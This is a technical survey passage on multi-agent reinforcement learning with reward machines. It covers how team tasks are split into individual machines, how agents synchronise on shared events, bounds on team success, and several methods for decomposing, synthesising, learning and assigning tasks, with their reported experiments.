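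Finding the fewest messages that the agents need can be difficult. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Communicate only when necessary*, first remove communication links that the task does not need and then add links until the task can be split. One new link can repair several violations, but it can also cause new ones, since agents that share another event must synchronise on it. In such cases, finding the smallest number of links requires an exhaustive search. Karimadini and Lin therefore give a simpler rule that makes any deterministic task automaton splittable but may use more links than necessary.

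These methods share all events of a type or none of them, so an agent that needs to know about one button press is told about every button press. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) instead labels each event with the team-machine state in which it occurs. In its main example, a team has to press a yellow plate twice. A knight presses it the first time and a rook the second, and the rook doesn't need to know about the first press.

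Klukas and Neary build one small machine for each labelled event. Its three states record whether the event may still be needed later, is possible now, or can no longer be needed. The machine reads its own event and any others that change this status. Together, the small machines reproduce the team machine state for state, and the designer doesn't have to search for suitable event sets.

For the generator task, this suggests a way to send agent 2 less information. If we ignore the unsafe transition for now, the small machine for G has to read only the event that completes the preparations, which is D if the pipe is already closed and P if the door is already open. Agent 2 still receives one message per successful run, as in the split that failed, but the message now comes only when both steps are done, so it means that the room is both open and safe.

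However, the unsafe transition violates a condition of Klukas and Neary's theorem. The team must still be able to reach the accepting end state from every other state, which rules out an error state. If the designer applies the construction to the full generator task anyway, no event is possible after success or after the unsafe event. Every small machine is therefore in its "no longer needed" state in both cases, and the composition can't distinguish success from the unsafe outcome.

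Without the unsafe transition, powering the generator too early has no effect on the machine, and the agents can still complete the task afterwards. Klukas and Neary instead avoid premature acts by having the team start one labelled event at a time. Their teams completed every final evaluation run on three benchmarks with five random seeds each, although episodes were sometimes longer than with the comparison methods because the agents took turns.

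The choice between the two repairs also affects privacy. Knowledge about the ramp requires no extra messages and reveals nothing about agent 1, but it applies only to that building. A message about the pipe works in any building, but agent 1 has to disclose the state of its work on every run. This disclosure matters little for a pipe, but more if a shared rule depends on something like whether a colleague has paid a debt. In that case, announcing only that the next step is now allowed would reveal less than reporting each payment.

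## Coordination rules as shared events

When one agent tells another that a door is open, the message coordinates them only if both of their reward machines change state in response. Two common coordination rules in the buttons task depend on this, and Neary and colleagues express both as shared events. "Wait until the other has finished" applies to A2, which can't reach the green button before A1 has pressed the yellow one. "Do this together" applies to A2 and A3, which must stand on the red button at the same time.

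### What each agent reports

The team's labelling function L takes every agent's position as input, but each agent sees only its own. Agent i therefore has a local labelling function Lᵢ, which takes as input the agent's own state and the state of its individual machine. Lᵢ outputs an event from the agent's set if the event is possible given those inputs, meaning that L would output it for at least one arrangement of the teammates and at least one team-machine state in the agent's current class.

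This means that while A2 waits, wherever it stands, L₂ outputs "yellow pressed" at every step until the press registers, because A1 might be on the yellow button at any moment. L₁ outputs it only when A1 is on the button. Applying the definition to all three shared events gives the following result.

| Shared event | Positions that matter | Agent that reports it from anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pressed | A1 on the yellow button | A2, while waiting for yellow |
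| Green pressed | A2 on the green button | A3, while waiting for green |
| Red pressed | A2 and A3 both on the red button | A1, while waiting for red |

The rule "wait until the other has finished" is a shared event that depends on one agent's position, and the waiting agent agrees by default. The rule "do this together" depends on the positions of at least two agents. Pressing the red button is a joint act for A2 and A3 and a signal for A1.

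### Synchronisation

If all the agents that share an event report it in the same step, all of their machines move; otherwise, none do. When A2 is on the red button and A3 is still on its way, L₁ and L₂ both output "red pressed", but L₃ does not, so no machine moves.

In Neary and colleagues' method, each agent checks with its teammates whenever its own function outputs a shared event. Taken literally, this rule makes A2 ask about the yellow button at every step. Since A2 always agrees, A1 could make these messages unnecessary by announcing the press once.

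The theory assumes that the agents finish this exchange within the step and that no message gets lost. Suppose A1's machine moved on yellow but A2 never received the confirmation. A1's machine has no second transition for yellow, so A1 would have no reason to press the button again, and A2 would keep waiting. A shared event records only that the agents agree on what happened, not that one owed it to another.

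Each local labelling function may output at most one event per step. The team can produce several, as long as no agent's set contains two of them. If the team machine has passed the bisimilarity check, the order in which it reads these events makes no difference, because they move different individual machines.

This restriction complicates rules about order. Suppose the generator task takes place in a building without the one-way ramp, and agent 2 observes the pipe as well as the door. If agent 1 closes the pipe in the same step in which agent 2 powers the generator, L₂ would have to output two events. The designer must decide whether such a tie breaks the rule, and define a separate event for it.

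### The theorem with synchronisation

The first theorem in Neary and colleagues' paper concerns sequences of events. Their second theorem concerns what the agents actually do, namely sequences of joint states. It has three conditions:

- The team machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition of the individual machines.
- L outputs an event exactly when the local labelling functions of all the agents that share it output that event.
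- The agents synchronise on shared events.

Then, for every sequence of joint states, the team machine outputs 1 if and only if every individual machine outputs 1. Each agent uses only its own position, its own machine and the synchronisation messages.

The proof shows, step by step through the sequence, that each agent's machine stays in the class containing the current team-machine state. If L outputs an event from agent i's set, all the agents that share the event report it, so agent i's machine moves too. If agent i reports an event that L does not output, then by the second condition at least one other agent does not report it, so synchronisation blocks it. Each agent therefore reads exactly the team's events that are in its set, and the result follows from the first theorem.

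Neary and colleagues assume that the agents move independently of one another. Separate training needs this assumption, because an agent that practises alone must face the same environment it will later face in the team. The theorem's proof does not use the assumption, because it deals with one given sequence at a time.

The coloured regions violate this assumption, so Corazza and colleagues let an agent's movements also depend on the state of its individual machine. A2 can then cross the yellow region once its machine has registered the yellow press. This works for all three regions of the buttons task, since each agent's event set includes the press that opens its own region. It doesn't work for two robots that block each other in a corridor, unless the designer adds events for the blocking.

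### From individual to team success

The team succeeds exactly when every agent completes its part, so the agents' individual chances of doing so, V₁ to Vₙ, determine bounds on the team's chance of success, V.

For the upper bound, every run in which the team succeeds is also a run in which agent i succeeds, so V can't exceed any Vᵢ. For the lower bound, the team fails if at least one agent fails. Agent i fails with probability 1 − Vᵢ, and the probability that at least one agent fails is at most the sum of these:

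1 − V ≤ (1 − V₁) + … + (1 − Vₙ)

Rearranging gives V ≥ V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1). A probability can't be negative, so the lower bound is 0 if the right-hand side is below 0. Neary and colleagues take both bounds from the Fréchet inequality, a standard result.

Suppose a team succeeds only when all three of its agents do, and each agent succeeds with probability 0.9. In 100 typical runs, each agent fails in ten. The team succeeds in 90 runs if the agents all fail in the same ten, and in 70 if no two fail in the same run, so its probability of success lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With ten such agents, the failures can be spread over all 100 runs, and the lower bound is 0. To guarantee 0.9 for a team of ten, the designer would need 0.99 from each agent.

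If the failures were independent, three agents would succeed together with probability 0.73 and ten with probability 0.35. But agents that wait for one another do not fail independently. In the buttons task, A1 can finish only after the red press, which also completes the parts of A2 and A3. The whole team has therefore finished whenever A1 has, so V equals V₁. If the red press occurs in 95% of runs and A1 reaches the goal in 90%, the team succeeds in 90%, although the lower bound is 80%.

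The bounds are more useful for designing a team than for testing one, because they help the designer decide how reliable each agent needs to be. In testing, measuring Vᵢ requires runs with the whole team, and the same runs give V directly.

Klukas and Neary get a different kind of guarantee from a stronger requirement. The agent must complete each act within a set time, with at least a set probability, from every situation in which the act may begin. Since their teams carry out one act at a time, the probabilities multiply. A sequence of ten acts at 0.9 each succeeds with probability at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, whereas the other bound gives 0. However, Klukas and Neary estimate the probabilities from trial runs and acknowledge that these estimates are not certified worst-case limits.

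### Training alone with simulated partners

Once the agents interact only through shared events, each of them can practise without the others. Neary and colleagues call their method decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines. Each agent trains in the environment by itself and repeats these steps:

1. The agent chooses an action on the basis of its position and its machine state, and moves.
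2. Its local labelling function outputs an event or nothing.
3. If the event belongs to this agent alone, the machine moves. If it is a shared event, the machine moves with probability 0.3, which stands in for the teammates' agreement.
4. The agent updates its table with the reward from its machine.

No teammate is learning at the same time, so non-stationarity does not arise.

While A2 stays on the red button, its machine registers the red press with probability 0.3 at each step. If A2 leaves, its machine goes back one state, further from the reward. A2 therefore learns to stay until its partner comes, although the team machine has no rule against leaving.

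Neary and colleagues call this approach optimistic, because the simulated partner always arrives eventually. The signal comes after 3.3 steps on average, and within ten steps in 97% of cases. A real partner may take much longer to cross the grid, or may never arrive.

The optimism can mislead an agent only when the agent has something better to do than wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for a reward that comes with probability 0.3 at each step is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.81, the same as a certain reward on the third step. Suppose the agent could also finish alone in ten steps, which is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. After training, it will prefer to wait. If the real partner arrives only on the twentieth step, waiting is worth about 0.14, and the agent should have gone ahead alone. Corazza and colleagues also used 0.3 for every shared event in their experiments, but a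 designer who knows how long a partner usually takes could choose a different value for each event.

### The 2021 experiments

In 2021, Neary and colleagues tested the method on the buttons task and two rendezvous tasks, one with two agents and one with ten. All three tasks used a ten-by-ten grid. In the rendezvous tasks, all the agents must be at a meeting point at the same time before each goes on to its own goal. The researchers ran each method ten times per task, with episodes of 1,000 steps, and measured how many steps the trained team needed to finish.

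The experiments compared the method with independent learners, hierarchical independent learners and, in the two-agent task only, a central learner. Each hierarchical learner separately learns when to start a subtask, such as "go to the yellow button", and how to carry it out.

The independent and hierarchical learners also received a memory of the team's progress, such as which buttons somebody had already pressed.

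In the two-agent rendezvous, the separately trained agents learned a successful policy more than ten times faster than the central learner, and the hierarchical learners did slightly better still. With ten agents, the separately trained agents learned quickly, but neither the hierarchical nor the independent learners found a successful policy in the training time allowed.

In the buttons task, the separately trained team finished 20 steps faster than the hierarchical one. Neary and colleagues think this is probably because the hierarchy had ruled out the best policies. They had made A1's option of going to the goal unavailable until somebody pressed the red button. An agent with a projected machine has no such restriction, so it can move up to the edge of the red region while it waits.

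The experiments support separate training for larger teams whose members meet only occasionally. For two agents that meet only once, they show no advantage of separate training over a hierarchy. They do not show how the method would perform on tasks in which the agents depend on each other at almost every step.

### When there is more than one way to meet

Separate training has a weakness that does not appear in any of the three tasks. Suppose two agents must meet at either the north gate or the south gate, and the team machine rewards both equally. Both agents' event sets contain "met at north" and "met at south", so each individual machine is identical to the team machine, and the split passes the bisimilarity check. Agent 1 starts near the north gate and agent 2 near the south gate. In training, each learns to go to the nearer gate, where the simulated partner soon appears. When the two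 agents are then run together, they stand at different gates until the episode ends.

Each agent succeeds almost every time in training, but the team never succeeds. This is consistent with the bounds, because V₁ and V₂ are also 0 in team play. Neither agent has broken a rule, but they lack a convention, and agents that train alone have no occasion to develop one. The designer can supply it by deleting one of the two transitions from the team machine, or can let a coordinator choose between them.

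### Rules with several conditions at once

The problem grows when a task allows many combinations of roles. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, use a task in which three agents have to get from one room to another. The door between the rooms is open only while agents hold down two of four buttons, a, b, c and d. One solution is the following:

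1. Agent 1 holds a and agent 2 holds b while agent 3 goes through.
2. Agent 1 stays on a and agent 3 presses c in the other room, so that agent 2 can go through.
3. Agent 3 stays on c and agent 2 presses d, so that agent 1 can go through.

Each step requires three conditions to hold at once, such as "agent 1 on a, agent 2 on b, agent 3 in the other room". A designer could define each such combination as a single event, as Neary and colleagues suggest. But there are four such plans and six ways to assign the three agents to each, which makes 24 routes. The team machine has 32 states.

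Zheng and Yu instead arrange the conditions in levels. The lowest level contains simple conditions, such as "agent 1 presses a". Each condition on the middle level stands for a plan with roles not yet assigned to agents, and the highest level stands for the team's task. Every condition has its own small reward machine, which reads the conditions one level below. The designer writes each of the four plans once, and the learner assigns agents to the roles.

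Learning also proceeds by level. The top policy chooses a plan and assigns the agents to roles. The policy for that plan chooses the next set of simple subtasks, and each agent's own policy chooses its moves. To limit the number of choices, an assignment must give every agent in the group exactly one subtask, and completing the chosen subtasks must move the machine to a new state. An assignment lasts at most 50 steps.

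In this task, only the hierarchy learned to get the agents through the door. Separately trained agents with projected machines failed, as did a two-level method without a reward machine at the higher level and independent learners that shared the 32-state machine. Zheng and Yu attribute the failure of the projected machines to the agents' strong dependence on one another. The lack of a convention may well have contributed, since agents that train separately have no way to agree on one of the 24 routes.

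The results on the other two tasks were less one-sided. In a navigation task, two, three or five agents had to cover a set of landmarks. The hierarchy did best at every team size. Projected machines also performed well after enough training, but their results were unstable, which Zheng and Yu attributed to agents reaching landmarks simultaneously. With two agents, both of the other methods did better than projected machines, much as the hierarchical learners had in 2021. In the third task, agents had to pick up objects at the same moment, and the hierarchy again did best. All these results come from ten runs per method.

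The hierarchy requires someone to write the plans in advance, which takes a good deal of knowledge and, as Zheng and Yu acknowledge, extensive human effort. The higher-level policies also assign subtasks to several agents at once, so the team needs a coordinator that tracks the state of the higher-level machines while the agents are working. This coordinator solves the problem of the two gates, but the agents lose some of the independence that made separate training attractive.

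### Agents that must act together throughout

In *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (2025), Trapasso and Jonsson replace the coordinator with a plan computed before training. They study "strongly coupled" agents, for which the effect of a joint action depends critically on every agent involved, as when several people lift a heavy object.

One planning format states how many agents may perform an action on the same object at once. Picking up a pen has the range [1, 1], so two agents can't pick up the same pen together. Pushing a heavy box has the range [2, N], where N is the size of the team, so at least two agents must push it together. Each coordination rule is thus a range attached to an action, and the planner takes it into account when it looks for a solution.

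The method then gives each agent a reward machine for the actions that involve it. In one example, two agents push a box from place a to place b, and agent 1 then takes a pen from a to c. Agent 1's machine has three transitions:

- both agents and the box are at a;
- agent 1 and the pen are at a;
- agent 1 is at c with the pen.

Each transition lists the conditions for the next action. Agent 1 learns to meet its own conditions and then stands still until the others have met theirs. When all the conditions hold, the push happens automatically. The agents have to broadcast the high-level effects of their actions so that they all know which conditions already hold. The machine has no branches, so the agents can't end up following different plans.

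Trapasso and Jonsson make three main assumptions. First, the joint actions and the goal are completely described in a planning language. Second, joint actions have deterministic outcomes, although an agent's own movements may be random. Third, every agent can stand still without anything happening to it. They expect to relax the second and third assumptions in later work, but not the first. The planner returns any plan that works, so the plan may be much longer than the shortest one.

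The experiments compare the method with independent learners and with a central learner that uses a hand-written reward machine. The table gives the number of training steps each team needed to reach a near-optimal policy.

| Domain | Agents | Trapasso and Jonsson's method | Central learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, task 1 | 2 | 600 | 21,000 |
| Office, task 2 | 2 | 900 | 65,000 |
| Office, task 3 | 5 | 215,000 | Not feasible |
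| Maze, three tasks | 8 | 63,000 to 1,167,000 | Not feasible |
| Temple, three tasks | 10 | 461,000 to 575,000 | Not feasible |

The independent learners solved none of the nine tasks within 1.7 million steps. These figures do not count the work of the planner, which determines how the agents will coordinate before they start to learn. Trapasso and Jonsson did not test projected machines, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the plan and how much from training the agents separately.

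Klukas and Neary's turn-taking method also covers tasks in which agents depend closely on one another. They assume that every agent can idle without interfering with the agents at work, rather than that agents move independently. In their main example, a gate opens only while one chess piece stands on a blue plate and another on a yellow one. The team treats this as two acts in sequence. The first piece steps onto its plate and idles there, keeping it down, and then the second piece goes to the other plate. A dispatching policy chooses each act, including which of two routes the team follows, so the pieces can't set off on different routes.

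When agents can hold a position, they can carry out a joint task by having one act and stay in place until the other joins it. This works for plates and buttons, but not for acts that must begin at the same instant, such as picking up two objects together. It also rules out parallel work, and Klukas and Neary list removing this restriction as future work.

In the office tasks, two managers must unlock a server room together for security reasons, a rule similar to the two-person rules that some organisations use for safes. In Trapasso and Jonsson's version, the door opens automatically once both managers are in the right area, and one manager alone can't open it. The rule is part of the environment, so nobody can break it. If one person could open the door alone, the reward machine would need a separate event for that act, with a transition that records the violation.

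## Deciding who does which part

The two managers at the server room do the same thing, so nobody has to decide who does what. In most team tasks the parts differ, and Neary and colleagues have the designer divide them up by choosing each agent's local event set. Later methods automate some of that work, but they differ in what the designer still has to supply and in what they guarantee about the result.

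### How a shared reward pays an idle agent

A designer could give every agent the whole team machine instead of dividing the task. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues use an example called Repairs to show what goes wrong. Three agents move around a grid. Any two of them must first meet at headquarters, which then sends a signal to a red station and a yellow station. The team must then visit both stations, in either order.

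Suppose agents 1 and 2 meet at headquarters and agent 2 then visits both stations, while agent 3 never moves. The team machine outputs a reward of 1, which all three agents receive, so agent 3 learns that standing still leads to reward. This is the credit assignment problem, in which an agent can't tell from a single team reward how much its own behaviour contributed.

Agent 3 may do better by helping than by standing still, because later rewards are worth less. Suppose the team finishes on step 30 without agent 3 but could finish on step 20 if agent 3 took one of the stations. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Shah and colleagues use for this task, agent 3 gets 0.95²⁹, or about 0.23, for standing still and 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, for helping. But early in training agent 3 moves more or less at random, which rarely makes the team any faster, so it has little chance to learn that helping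 earns it a larger reward.

Individual machines solve this problem only if each one includes an event that its own agent has to bring about. If only agent 3's event set contains the red station, agent 3 gets no reward until the station is visited, and its teammates have little reason to go there. If agent 3's set contains only the signal, its machine outputs 1 as soon as the other two agents meet, so agent 3 is again rewarded even if it does nothing.

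### Searching for valid event sets

*Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Smith, Neary and Topcu, 2023) presents an automatic search for the event sets. According to Shah and colleagues, the designer supplies the team machine and can also list events that a given agent's set must or must not contain, and state how useful each event is to each agent. The search keeps only valid divisions, those that pass the bisimilarity check. Among these, it selects for few events per agent, sets of similar size and high usefulness.

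The lists shrink the search. In the buttons task, each of the eight events can be in or out of each of the three sets, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations. Shah and colleagues keep the events about A2 standing on the red button out of the other agents' sets and do the same for A3, which leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations.

An event can also be left out of every agent's set. It is then forbidden to all of them, because each agent's individual machine treats it as an accident and moves to a state from which the agent can't complete its part. Smith and colleagues give this move a reward of −1, which Shah and colleagues change to 0.

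The search guarantees that the team completes its task if every agent completes its part, but not that every agent can complete its part. For example, it may leave "yellow pressed" out of A1's set, so that A1 no longer has a duty to press the button and A2 waits in vain. This division is still valid, and it scores better on the average number of events per agent, which falls from 4 to 3.7, although the sets become less equal in size. The designer can prevent this by listing yellow as a required event for A1, but only if they know the map.

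### Letting training choose the division

Even if all the agents can do their parts, a valid division may work poorly in the environment. The two stations in Repairs lie in a hazardous region that only one agent can occupy at a time. The agents don't know this in advance, and the team machine doesn't include it. The search also doesn't account for distances, which affect whether one agent should visit both stations or two agents should visit one each.

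Shah and colleagues therefore let the agents find out during training. Their method, LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), takes the ten divisions that Smith and colleagues' search ranks highest, without any information about usefulness. It then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the method selects one of the ten divisions and gives each agent its individual machine.
2. The agents act together in the environment. They all use copies of one neural network, which receives the agent's observation, the selected division, the state of the agent's own machine and the state of the team machine.
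3. The method records each agent's reward and updates its estimate of how well that division works.

All divisions use the same network, so practice under one helps with the others. An agent that learns to reach headquarters under a poor division can use that skill under a better one.

Selecting a division is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try them all but shouldn't waste many coins on bad ones. LOTaD uses a standard solution, the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the score of options that it has rarely tried. A division's score is the average of its agents' value estimates. For one agent's part, after H further episodes with that division, the estimate is

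V = r_H + α r_(H−1) + α² r_(H−2) + …

where r_h is the agent's reward in episode h. With α below 1, old results would gradually lose weight, as they should while the agents are still improving. However, Shah and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments. Taken literally, the formula then gives a division a higher value simply because the team has used it more often.

The agents also receive a small reward when the whole team succeeds. Suppose agent 3 has visited the yellow station and completed its part. If it stays there, agent 2 can't enter the region to reach the red station. Agent 3's individual machine gives it no reason to move, but the team reward does. Used alone, the team reward encourages idleness, but here it usefully supplements the individual rewards.

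The experiments compared LOTaD with two other methods in five environments: Repairs, the buttons task, a task in which two agents press four buttons, and two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. One method used the division that Smith and colleagues' search ranked first, and the other gave every agent the whole team machine. Over five random seeds, LOTaD did best in all five environments and giving every agent the whole machine did worst. Using the top-ranked division gave uneven results because many divisions tied for first place and the method picked one of them arbitrarily.

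The comparison favours LOTaD somewhat, since its curves show the best result among its ten candidates at each point. A further test gives clearer evidence for including the state of the team machine in the agents' input. Without it, the agents largely failed at Repairs and learned more slowly and less reliably in the narrower kitchen. Removing it made little difference in the other environments, where agents can't get in each other's way. Shah and colleagues also varied the number of candidates in the four-button task. Learning was harder with very few candidates, which may include no good division, and with very many, which take too much exploration.

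LOTaD still guarantees that each candidate is valid, but not that the list contains a good division or that training will find it. The method also reduces privacy somewhat, because an agent that tracks the team machine has to learn about every event, including those that projection would have hidden from it.

### Deriving the machines from a strategy

In Varricchione and colleagues' method, the designer describes the environment as a simplified game and states the goal as a logical formula. A program then looks for a strategy that reaches the goal, and the method turns this strategy into reward machines without requiring a team machine.

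For the buttons task, the simplified game has five states: nothing pressed, yellow pressed, yellow and green pressed, all three pressed, and goal reached. It leaves out the grid and treats "press yellow" as a single action. Agent A1 can observe the yellow and red buttons and the goal, A2 can observe all three buttons, and A3 can observe the green and red buttons.

The goal is a formula in alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can bring about:

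⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ ⊤ U Goal

Agt is the whole team, U means "until", and ⊤ is always true. The formula means that the team has a strategy for eventually reaching the goal, with no other condition to maintain on the way. Replacing ⊤ with an invariant would add a prohibition.

A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model, then searches for the strategy. It considers only uniform strategies, in which an agent acts the same way in any two states that it can't tell apart. A3, for example, can't distinguish the start from the state after the yellow press, so it must do the same in both. The agents face five choices between acting and waiting: A1 at the yellow button and the goal, A2 at the green and red buttons, and A3 at the red one. There are therefore 2⁵ = 32 uniform strategies, and only one reaches the goal.

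| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press yellow | Wait | Wait | Yellow pressed |
| 2 | Wait | Press green | Wait | Green pressed |
| 3 | Wait | Press red | Press red | Red pressed |
| 4 | Go to goal | Wait | Wait | Goal reached |

The record of this strategy, called a witness, is a chain of five states. The method builds the team machine by replacing the actions on each link with their effects, shown in the last column. It builds an individual machine by merging the states in which the agent observes the same facts. A1 can't see the green press, so the states before and after that press merge, and A1's machine again has four states in the order yellow, red, goal. A2's machine has four states and A3's has three. Each machine also has an error state for violations of an invariant. The agents can't enter it here because the invariant is ⊤, which is never false.

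Projecting the hand-written team machine gave A2 a machine with five states and A3 one with four. The synthesised machines are smaller because the simplified game treats pressing the red button as one joint action, without separate events for stepping onto and off it. A2's machine therefore doesn't return to an earlier state when A2 steps off the button.

The definition of the reward needs some interpretation because it formally gives an agent 1 on the visible effect of the team's last action, but A2 and A3 can't see the goal event. In Varricchione and colleagues' explanation, an agent instead receives the reward for any move into a machine state that stands for the completed task. On that reading, A2 and A3 receive their reward at the red press, as they do with projection.

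This method needs no bisimilarity check, because Varricchione and colleagues prove that the individual machines together give the same rewards as the team machine on every sequence of events that can occur while the team follows the strategy. The designer must ensure that the simplified game is a safe abstraction, meaning that the agents can carry out each of its steps in the real environment from every position they could be in. If the model checker finds no strategy, the method produces no machines.

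Varricchione and colleagues trained the agents with Neary and colleagues' algorithm and compared the synthesised machines with hand-written ones. For the buttons task, they ran the training ten times for 250,000 steps each and tested the team every 1,000 steps. For the ten-agent rendezvous, they ran it ten times for 150,000 steps each. The agents learned about as quickly with either kind of machine on both tasks, so the advantage of synthesis is that nobody has to write the team machine.

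A rendezvous task with 25 agents tested how the method scales. Each agent trains alone, so training took about as many steps as with ten agents. But the model checker took 23 hours to produce the witness, because the number of possible strategies multiplies with each additional agent.

Varricchione and colleagues also tested two agents that chase moving targets in a continuous space and must catch the last one at the same time. The separately trained agents learned to do this, although the time they needed varied a lot. A centrally trained pair never succeeded, but it had no reward machine to track its progress, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain comes from dividing the task.

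### Learning the machines from experience

The designer may not know the task's structure well enough to write a team machine or a simplified game. In *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2023) let each agent learn its own reward machine. Each agent is given its events and a signal when it has completed its part, but not the steps that lead there.

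Each agent starts with a machine that has an initial state, a final state and no transition between them. The agent explores and records the events of each episode. Suppose A3 completes its part after the events green, on red, off red, on red and red pressed. The full sequence becomes an example of success, and every shorter beginning of it an example of an incomplete task. A program for learning logical rules searches for a machine that reaches its final state on all the successes and on none of the incomplete sequences. If it finds none, it adds a state and tries again. When the agent later reaches the machine's final state without completing its part, that sequence becomes a new example and the program revises the machine. The agent then has to relearn its table from scratch.

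Ardon and colleagues tested the method on seven-by-seven grids, with five random seeds. They compared agents that learned their machines with agents that had correct machines from the start and agents that had none. In the buttons task, all three teams reached the full reward. The team that learned its machines got there much sooner than the team without machines, although the team without machines eventually finished the task in fewer steps. In a two-agent rendezvous, the team that learned its machines reached the full reward, while the team without machines failed.

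Learning one machine for the whole team didn't work. In the buttons task, the program reached its one-hour time limit. In the rendezvous task, the team never completed it in a million steps, so there were no successful runs to learn from.

The machine that A2 learned in the buttons task lacked one transition, the step back when A2 leaves the red button. The program looks for the smallest machine that separates complete from incomplete sequences. The red press can't occur while A2 is off the button, so no sequence contradicts the simpler machine.

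This omission is harmless for the task but suggests a problem for norms. A learned machine distinguishes only between acts that affect whether the agent completes its part. If A2 had a duty to stay on the button, and leaving only delayed the task, the machine wouldn't record the breach. It could also miss a prohibition that the agent never broke during training.

The method guarantees that each machine is the smallest one that fits its agent's examples, but it doesn't check whether the machines together describe the team's task. Ardon and colleagues also assume that someone has already divided the task, so their agents learn how to do their parts but not who should do which part.

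### Assigning tasks after training

With all these methods, a new team task requires new training. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents on a wide range of randomly generated tasks, so that they can be given new ones afterwards. Each task is a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a sequence of events but outputs no rewards of its own. A typical task is to reach token 6 and then token 8 on a grid. Once the agent has reached token 6, the automaton shrinks to "reach token 8", so the agent doesn't need to remember what it has already done.

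Each agent's network receives the agent's own task and those of its teammates, all encoded as lists of numbers. The agents need to know one another's tasks because doors open only while somebody stands on the matching button. The team gets a reward R of 1 when everyone has finished, and each agent gets an additional reward for its own progress:

Rᵢ = R + γΦᵢ(next) − Φᵢ(now)

Φᵢ is 1 if agent i has completed its task and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, an agent gains 0.99 for finishing its task while others are still working, then loses 0.01 per step until the whole team is done. Some agents in training have no task, so their Φᵢ is 1 from the start and they lose 0.01 on every step until the team finishes. In one run, one of these agents stood on a button so that its teammate could reach a single token in the next room instead of two in the teammate's own room.

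When a team receives a list of tasks, the agents can use what they have learned to decide who does which task. For each possible assignment, every agent estimates its expected reward, and the team chooses the assignment with the highest total. Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested this with two and four agents, in 1,000 episodes for each of five random seeds. The table shows how often the whole team succeeded. Training tasks had up to five states, and the larger tasks had up to ten.

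| Layout | Random assignment | Assignment by estimates | Larger tasks, assignment by estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, 2 agents | 82.1% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Rooms, 2 agents | 86.6% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| Buttons, 4 agents | 73.6% | 74.1% | 35.7% |
| Rooms, 4 agents | 79.5% | 83.0% | 40.0% |

Choosing the assignment helps modestly in the "rooms" layouts, where agents start near different tokens, and hardly at all in the "buttons" layouts, where their positions are nearly equivalent. Changes to the training method had larger effects. Without the additional reward, no version learned to perform well. Without pretrained encodings of the tasks, success in the four-agent "buttons" layout fell from 74.1% to 57.8%.

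The assignment is the best one only if the agents' estimates are accurate. The team also has to compare every possible assignment, and there are 24 for four agents and about 3.6 million for ten. Each agent observes the whole environment and all the tasks, so the method lacks the privacy that small event sets provide.

The team's task must also be specified as a list of separate tasks, one for each agent. In these experiments, each agent's task refers only to tokens that the agent itself reaches. A rule that one agent must wait for another to act, as in the shelf example, would need labels that also include what teammates have done.

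### What the designer still has to know

All five methods assume that a labelling function already exists, so someone has to define the events. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | The designer supplies | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Team machine, and optional preferences about events | If every agent completes its part, the team completes its task |
| Shah and colleagues | Team machine, and optional lists of events | The same for each candidate, but not that training finds the best one |
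| Varricchione and colleagues | Simplified game and goal formula | Individual and team rewards match while the team follows the strategy |
| Ardon and colleagues | One part per agent and a signal on completion | Each machine is the smallest that fits the agent's examples |
| Yalcinkaya and colleagues | One automaton per agent | The assignment is the best one if the estimates are exact |

If a group has already agreed on a norm, methods that start from a team machine seem most suitable, because the designer can write the norm down and check each division against it. Synthesis is more convenient if the group has agreed only on a result and perhaps an invariant. Learning the machines from experience is least suitable, because the agents would infer the norm from whatever happens to bring rewards.

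### One convention or several

Agents can often comply with a shared rule in several ways, as in the task with two gates. If a designer gave this task to Varricchione and colleagues' method, the model checker would stop at the first strategy that works. Both individual machines would then include only one gate, and the agents would have a convention that nobody had chosen.

This prevents agents that train separately from waiting at different gates. But the simplified game contains no distances, so the chosen gate may be the farther one for both agents. The machines are also stricter than the rule, because two agents that meet at the other gate receive no reward even though they have done what the team wanted.

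How tightly the method constrains the agents depends on how detailed the simplified game is. In the buttons task, it doesn't specify whether A2 or A3 steps onto the red button first, because the game treats the press as a single joint action. In a single-agent office task, the synthesised machine required the agent to collect the mail before the coffee, although either order would work.

Such an order can delay the reward. Suppose the coffee, the mail and the office are two, five and nine steps along a corridor. An agent that may collect the coffee first needs nine steps, while one that must collect the mail first needs 15 because it has to go back for the coffee. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth about 0.43 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

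The alternative is a maximally permissive reward machine, which the same researchers developed for single agents in 2024. They build it from all the partial-order plans for a task, which fix the order of two acts only if one must come before the other. The machine accepts every order that these plans allow, and the agent learns which one is best. Varricchione and colleagues report that such machines lead to higher rewards than machines based on a single plan, both in theory and in a domain inspired by Minecraft. However, the machines are larger. For five errands that can be done in any order, a machine based on a single plan needs six states, while one that allows every order needs 2⁵ = 32, one for each set of completed errands.

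Extending this to teams is harder, because a permissive machine would again let one agent go to the north gate and the other to the south. Varricchione and colleagues note that the agents would have to agree on a strategy, for example by communicating. Agents that train together, as in LOTaD, may at least settle on a convention through experience.

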